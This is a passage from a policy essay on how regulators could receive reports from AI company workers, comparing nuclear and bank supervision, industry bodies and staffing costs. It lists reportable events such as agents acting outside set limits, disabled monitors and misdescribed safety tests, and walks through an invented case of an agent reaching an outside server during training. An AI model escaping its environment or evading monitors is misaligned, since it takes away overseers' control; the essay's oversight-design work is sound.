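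| Infrastructure engineers, who keep the run going | An agent connecting to an outside server, or a monitor that someone has switched off | A deadline, and the hope that it is only a software fault |
| Security staff | An unexplained copy of a model, or an agent using someone's password | Strict duties of confidentiality |
| Data-centre technicians | Machines drawing full power after managers say the run has stopped, or an emergency cut-off that doesn't work | An employer that wants to keep the developer as a customer |
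| Contractors who test or grade a model's answers | Dangerous answers that never appear in the published results | Short contracts, and no contact with the safety team |

Of the people in this table, California's frontier AI law clearly protects only those whose job is to manage the most serious risks. A new channel should cover everyone in the table, because their observations may make sense only together. At Davis-Besse, nobody connected the red deposits with the clogged filters in time. At a training site, a technician who sees busy machines may assume that another customer is using them, while an engineer who finds a program with no owner may assume that a colleague forgot to label it. An official who hears from both has a reason to ask what is running.

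### Supervising AI developers like banks

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post by Wills for the research organisation GovAI, proposes that public officials supervise developers much as they supervise banks. Officials could read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at all levels. They could decide for themselves how to act on what they learned, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or, in an extreme case, revoking a licence. Only companies that accepted supervision could legally train models above a certain size.

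Wills's main reason is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules would work. A rule written today may soon be out of date, whereas supervisors can learn about a company first and tighten their demands if they find a serious risk. They can also find out about models that a company uses only internally.

The same freedom is the proposal's main weakness. An official with wide discretion can be arbitrary with one company and lenient with another, and neither can be sure in advance what will satisfy the official. Wills acknowledges this problem but thinks careful design and good hiring can control it. Under his proposal, supervisors choose whom to interview, so a channel for workers' reports would also need a law that lets employees start the conversation.

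A more demanding version, *dedicated continuous supervision*, assigns each company a permanent team of supervisors who receive a constant flow of information. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Supporters of this approach don't think the team has to work on site. One American bank regulator tends to keep staff permanently at the banks it supervises, while British regulators tend not to, because they can do almost all financial supervision remotely. The same is probably true of AI, except that officials who need to examine a model's inner workings should do so on the company's premises, where the model is harder to steal.

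This is convincing for reading logs, but a worried engineer cannot stop a remote official in the corridor. A remote team would need another way to become familiar to staff, such as regular visits and short conversations with employees it picks at random.

### An industry body under federal supervision

Several recent proposals use the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Membership is compulsory, the industry provides the funding, and the rules are legally binding. Thomas (2026) reports in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Google, the head of Google DeepMind and the US Treasury secretary have all backed some version of this model for AI.

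An industry body could pay AI engineers more than a government agency can. Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year and points out that Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. An industry body could also write technical rules faster than an agency. It would be harder for a president to control, because presidents can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but could not remove the members of a private board.

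Thomas's plan includes an internal route for safety concerns. Each developer would name safety officers, who would form an industry-wide committee. It would be modelled on a committee that can raise emerging risks directly with the board of the body overseeing the reliability of the American electricity grid. AI safety officers might also need a licence from the new body, which would give them professional standing independent of their employer.

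For an engineer, though, a safety officer is still a colleague whom the company chose, so the body would need to take reports from any employee. Industry representatives would hold just under half of the board seats in Thomas's plan, so the body would also need to keep reports away from board members who come from the accused company.

The most common criticism is about who pays. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let industry fund shared testing equipment but not decisions about what counts as safe. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, also draws on finance to conclude that such bodies can play only a narrow role alongside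 public oversight.

An industry scheme might leave out in-person inspections and whistleblower reports. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of how to protect AI developers from theft and misuse, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) examined seven American security regimes and sketched three for AI. Only the government-enforced one includes those two checks, and the researchers expect it to achieve the most security and be the most expensive for companies. The other two, a federal purchasing scheme and an industry certificate, rely on outside auditors, scans and companies' own incident reports.

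Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants outside specialists such as METR to work inside AI companies on the government's behalf, with a direct line to it. He thinks government officials would be too intrusive there and that staff would avoid them. He predicts that if officials joined a safety team's message channel, "the channel would go quiet."

Leicht may be right about the first few months. But workers at nuclear plants do talk to federal inspectors, who can act on what they hear. His specialists could only inform the government, and until Congress passes a law, he expects the government to act by calling the company. A worker who takes a serious risk to report something may want more than that. His arrangement would be most useful as a first step, since it could begin before a new agency had hired anyone.

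### Choosing who receives the report

Any regulator would need staff to take workers' calls. The obvious American candidate is the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has relevant expertise but only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). At Thomas's benchmark, that would pay for ten engineers and nothing else. In November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

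Thomas would build a new supervisor around the centre, while other proposals would start from scratch. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a department for AI and permanently ban superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan to set up an authority to oversee companies that hold a federal charter. The plan would also give workers a union representative on each company's board and require an independent chief safety officer to report to that board.

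For workers, the choice of department matters less than three practical points. A technical specialist should be on duty at all hours, because an ordinary call-taker may not recognise an emergency. One office should take every report and pass it on where necessary. Workers should also have a second place to report, such as a congressional committee, in case that office ignores the report.

### What workers could report without a rulebook

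If the channel accepted only reports of violations, it would miss many of the dangers that worry staff most. A nuclear worker can often point to a broken procedure, but AI has few comparable rules, and Nguyen and colleagues say there is "no settled science" of assessing frontier models.

The NRC's definition of an allegation offers a way round this, because it includes inadequacies as well as improprieties. A worker can report that a safeguard is too weak without naming the rule it breaks. An AI channel could use the same broad test and add a few examples:

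- an agent that acts outside the limits its developer set;
- a monitor or cut-off that someone has disabled, or that doesn't work;
- a safety test that staff skipped, stopped early or described inaccurately;
- a copy of a model in a place where it shouldn't be;
- pressure to leave any of these out of the records.

All of these describe events that an official can check. A report that "the model is becoming dangerous" is much harder to assess, and two good researchers may disagree about it. The channel should accept that report too, but the official would first have to ask what the worker had seen.

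Companies' own promises can supply some of the missing rules. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American AI policy group ARI, would require each developer to publish the conditions under which it would stop developing or using a model. Government examiners would check separately whether the company follows its plan and whether the plan is good enough. An engineer could prompt the first check by reporting that the company carried on after its conditions for stopping were met, or the second by reporting that the conditions are set so high that no model will ever meet them.

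### Private contact on monitored devices

AI companies have good reason to monitor their laptops and networks, because a thief who copied a model could take billions of dollars' worth of work. The same monitoring could show who visited the regulator's website. Notices should therefore tell staff to use their own phones, off the company's network. A law could also forbid companies to search their monitoring records for the person who made a report, though it would be hard to prove that a security team had done so.

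The company's system may also record which logs officials open, which could point to the worker who made the report. As with the pump records, an official can make the source less obvious by looking at a week of logs from twenty environments, or can copy the logs to a locked machine on the premises and search them there. The channel would also need a rule, equivalent to the NRC's ban on announcing inspectors, that stops managers from tracking what officials read.

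Trade secrets are easier to protect if workers only say which log to open and the official reads it inside the company. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every company's models would attract foreign spies. There would be less to steal if officials kept only short notes and left the models at the companies. ARI would also exempt trade secrets in companies' filings from freedom of information requests.

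Some reports will contain dangerous details, such as a method of making a weapon. The hotline should tell callers to leave these out until they can speak to someone with a security clearance.

### The power to stop a run

An official first needs to be able to order the company to keep its logs, since it may delete them routinely, and then to hand them over. Stopping a training run is more drastic and sometimes doesn't address the problem. If an agent has already reached another company's computers, pausing its training won't remove it from them, and it may be more urgent to cut off its network access and cancel its passwords.

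Developers should usually be able to afford a short pause in training. Idle chips are expensive, but developers already restart failed runs from saved versions. A pause of several weeks could make a company lose its lead over a rival, so no official should be able to impose one alone.

ARI's blueprint sensibly limits emergency orders. Senior officials named in the law could immediately halt development or use of a model, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. A worker's account could justify the first order, and officials would then have three days to find logs that support the account.

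Congress has considered narrower powers too. A draft that senators were negotiating in September would have let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A power that applied only to releases would come too late if an agent escaped during training.

### An agent outside its test environment

The following case and its times are invented. A company is training a model to carry out long programming tasks. Its agents are supposed to stay in a sealed test environment. One evening, an infrastructure engineer sees an agent exchanging data with a server outside the company. The run manager says it is a logging fault and wants to finish the run by Friday.

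The regulator has the powers described above in both versions. The first version has a hotline with a specialist on call, and the second adds a resident official who is allowed to read the company's logs.

| Time | Hotline alone | With a resident official |
|---|---|---|
| 21:40 | The engineer sees the connection and tells the manager | The same |
| 22:10 | The manager decides to continue | The same |
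| 22:45 | The engineer calls the hotline from the car park, and the call-taker alerts the specialist | The engineer calls the resident, who drives in |
| 23:30 | The specialist calls back, but the engineer is at home and can't see the logs | The resident opens the night's logs for every test environment |
| 00:15 | The specialist orders the company to keep its logs and send copies | The logs confirm the connection, and the manager still refuses to stop |
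| 00:45 | The company's lawyer looks for someone who can find them | A senior official orders the company to cut off the agent and pause the run |
| 08:30 | The copies arrive | Specialists are tracing what the agent did |
| 11:00 | The specialist confirms the connection, and a senior official gives the same order | The company and the regulator discuss when to restart |

The order comes about 3 hours after the engineer first saw the problem in one version and more than 13 hours after in the other. Most of the difference comes from the resident's access to the logs. A remote official with the same access could have started reading before 23:00, without the drive. The resident's presence matters more at 22:45, when the engineer has to decide whether to call at all, because it is easier to call someone you know than a number on a notice.

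Three hours is still a long time for software that can act in seconds. The engineer was best placed to prevent harm, and could have cut the connection at 21:41 if the company had allowed it. The operators at Watts Bar were in a similar position. A good supervisor would therefore check in advance that the staff on duty are allowed to isolate an agent without asking permission, and that nobody has suffered for doing so.

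If the manager were right and the "outside" server belonged to the company, the resident would see this in the logs by midnight and go home. The specialist on the hotline would have to choose between pausing a healthy run and waiting until morning. When officials can check quickly, false alarms do less harm, which also makes it safer to encourage reports.

Neither version keeps the engineer anonymous, because the manager heard the concern an hour before the regulator did and will know who called. Protection from retaliation would matter more here than confidentiality.

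### A rough estimate of the staff

As an illustration, if the United States gave each of five frontier developers a team of 15 to 20 people, the size of the Federal Reserve's supervisory teams in 2014, it would need 75 to 100 people. The NRC has about 150 resident inspectors. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and ten would need up to 200 people. Bank supervisors also do much more than listen to workers, while the NRC's resident inspectors can call on specialists in the regional offices who are not counted in the 150.

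Covering the night is a large part of the cost. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is a little over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays. Separate posts at five companies would therefore need about 25 people, while a shared duty desk would need about five, with residents on call as in the invented case.

Even if each of the 100 people cost $1 million a year, which is unlikely because many would be lawyers and investigators, the total would be $100 million. That is ten times CAISI's budget but only about a quarter more than the roughly $80 million Britain spends on its counterpart, according to the Associated Press comparison.

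The money should come from the industry, but no company that the officials inspect should control it. ARI would have developers pay the fees for accredited private examiners into a fund that the regulator runs. Thomas would charge the firms that sell computing power, within upper and lower limits set by law, so that no single developer could threaten to withhold its share.

### Capture, politics and a moving target

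An official on a government salary who works beside engineers earning several times as much may start thinking about a job at the company. ARI would restrict moves between examiners and the companies they examine, and rotate the teams. One proposal would move AI supervisors at least every five years, compared with the NRC's seven. Three years might suit AI better, because the systems change quickly and an official's knowledge of them goes out of date sooner. The moves should be staggered so that staff always have an official they already know. Teams can also compare how several companies handle the same problem, such as switched-off monitors, which makes it harder for any company to present a bad habit as normal.

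These restrictions make hiring harder, because the companies want the same specialists who could judge a worker's report, and a long ban on returning to industry would put many of them off. Wills hopes that the chance to make important decisions will attract some people despite the lower pay. Nguyen and colleagues propose offering scholarships in return for public service and making evaluation a career of its own. Both measures would take years. In the meantime, a regulator could borrow staff from research organisations, provided those staff don't handle reports about companies that pay their organisations.

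Political misuse is harder to guard against. A government could use a worker's complaint as an excuse to stop a company it disliked, though it could also do this without a new channel. According to Thomas, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable a model earlier in 2026 by imposing export controls, which it lifted after informal negotiations. A court that reviews an order within days is a fairly good defence against such misuse.

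Court review does not protect against officials who do nothing. If the White House told a regulator to ignore a report about a favoured company, there would be no order for a court to review, and the engineer would hear nothing. It would help to set a deadline for replying, give the engineer a right to take the report to Congress, and publish a count of reports that officials closed without looking at the logs. Lau and colleagues report that a group of House members formed a caucus in November that plans to assess AI incidents, but it expects to rely on its members' contacts. A committee that can issue subpoenas would be a better place for the engineer to take the report.

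The channel may also stop fitting the technology as it changes. A threshold based on computing power could miss a small model with dangerous abilities, and a future agent might not need a large training run. This is another reason to define reportable dangers by what people see happen. ARI would end its whole scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which would force a review but could also close the channel just as staff had begun to trust it. People who have already reported should stay protected even if the scheme ends.

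### What carries over from nuclear plants

Much of the NRC's practice concerns people more than reactors, so it would need little adjustment. The table sorts the main features.

| Feature of nuclear practice | How it would work for AI |
|---|---|
| **Carries over** | |
| A notice that the regulator writes and every company must display | The same, with an electronic copy for remote staff and contractors |
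| Reports from anyone, without proof or a named violation | The same |
| Private talks with any worker | The same, with no approved list |
| At least two residents | The same |
| **Needs changing** | |
| Free movement around the plant | Permission to read logs, test results and internal messages as well |
| A ban on announcing inspectors | A ban on tracking what officials read |
| A review board within 30 days | A decision within hours if a run is under way |
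| Up to seven years at one site | Shorter, staggered postings |
| **No counterpart yet** | |
| A licence that the regulator can suspend | A new law would have to create one |
| Detailed technical rules | Companies' own safety plans, with federal minimum standards later |
| Specialists with decades of experience | A small number of people, mostly working in the industry |

The lack of a licence for AI sites affects the rest of the table, because an NRC resident's requests get much of their weight from the plant's licence. Wills's ban on unsupervised training would give AI officials' requests similar weight, as would Jayapal's charters. But Jayapal's plan is an outline that doesn't yet define an AI company, and the Sanders and Casar bill is still in committee.

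Congress might agree on a contact route for staff, which is a smaller measure than giving officials the right to read a company's logs. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that the leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules, with no consensus on which would be in the final law. A contact route could easily be added to any of these, but the right to read logs would need a separate law or a large part of another one.
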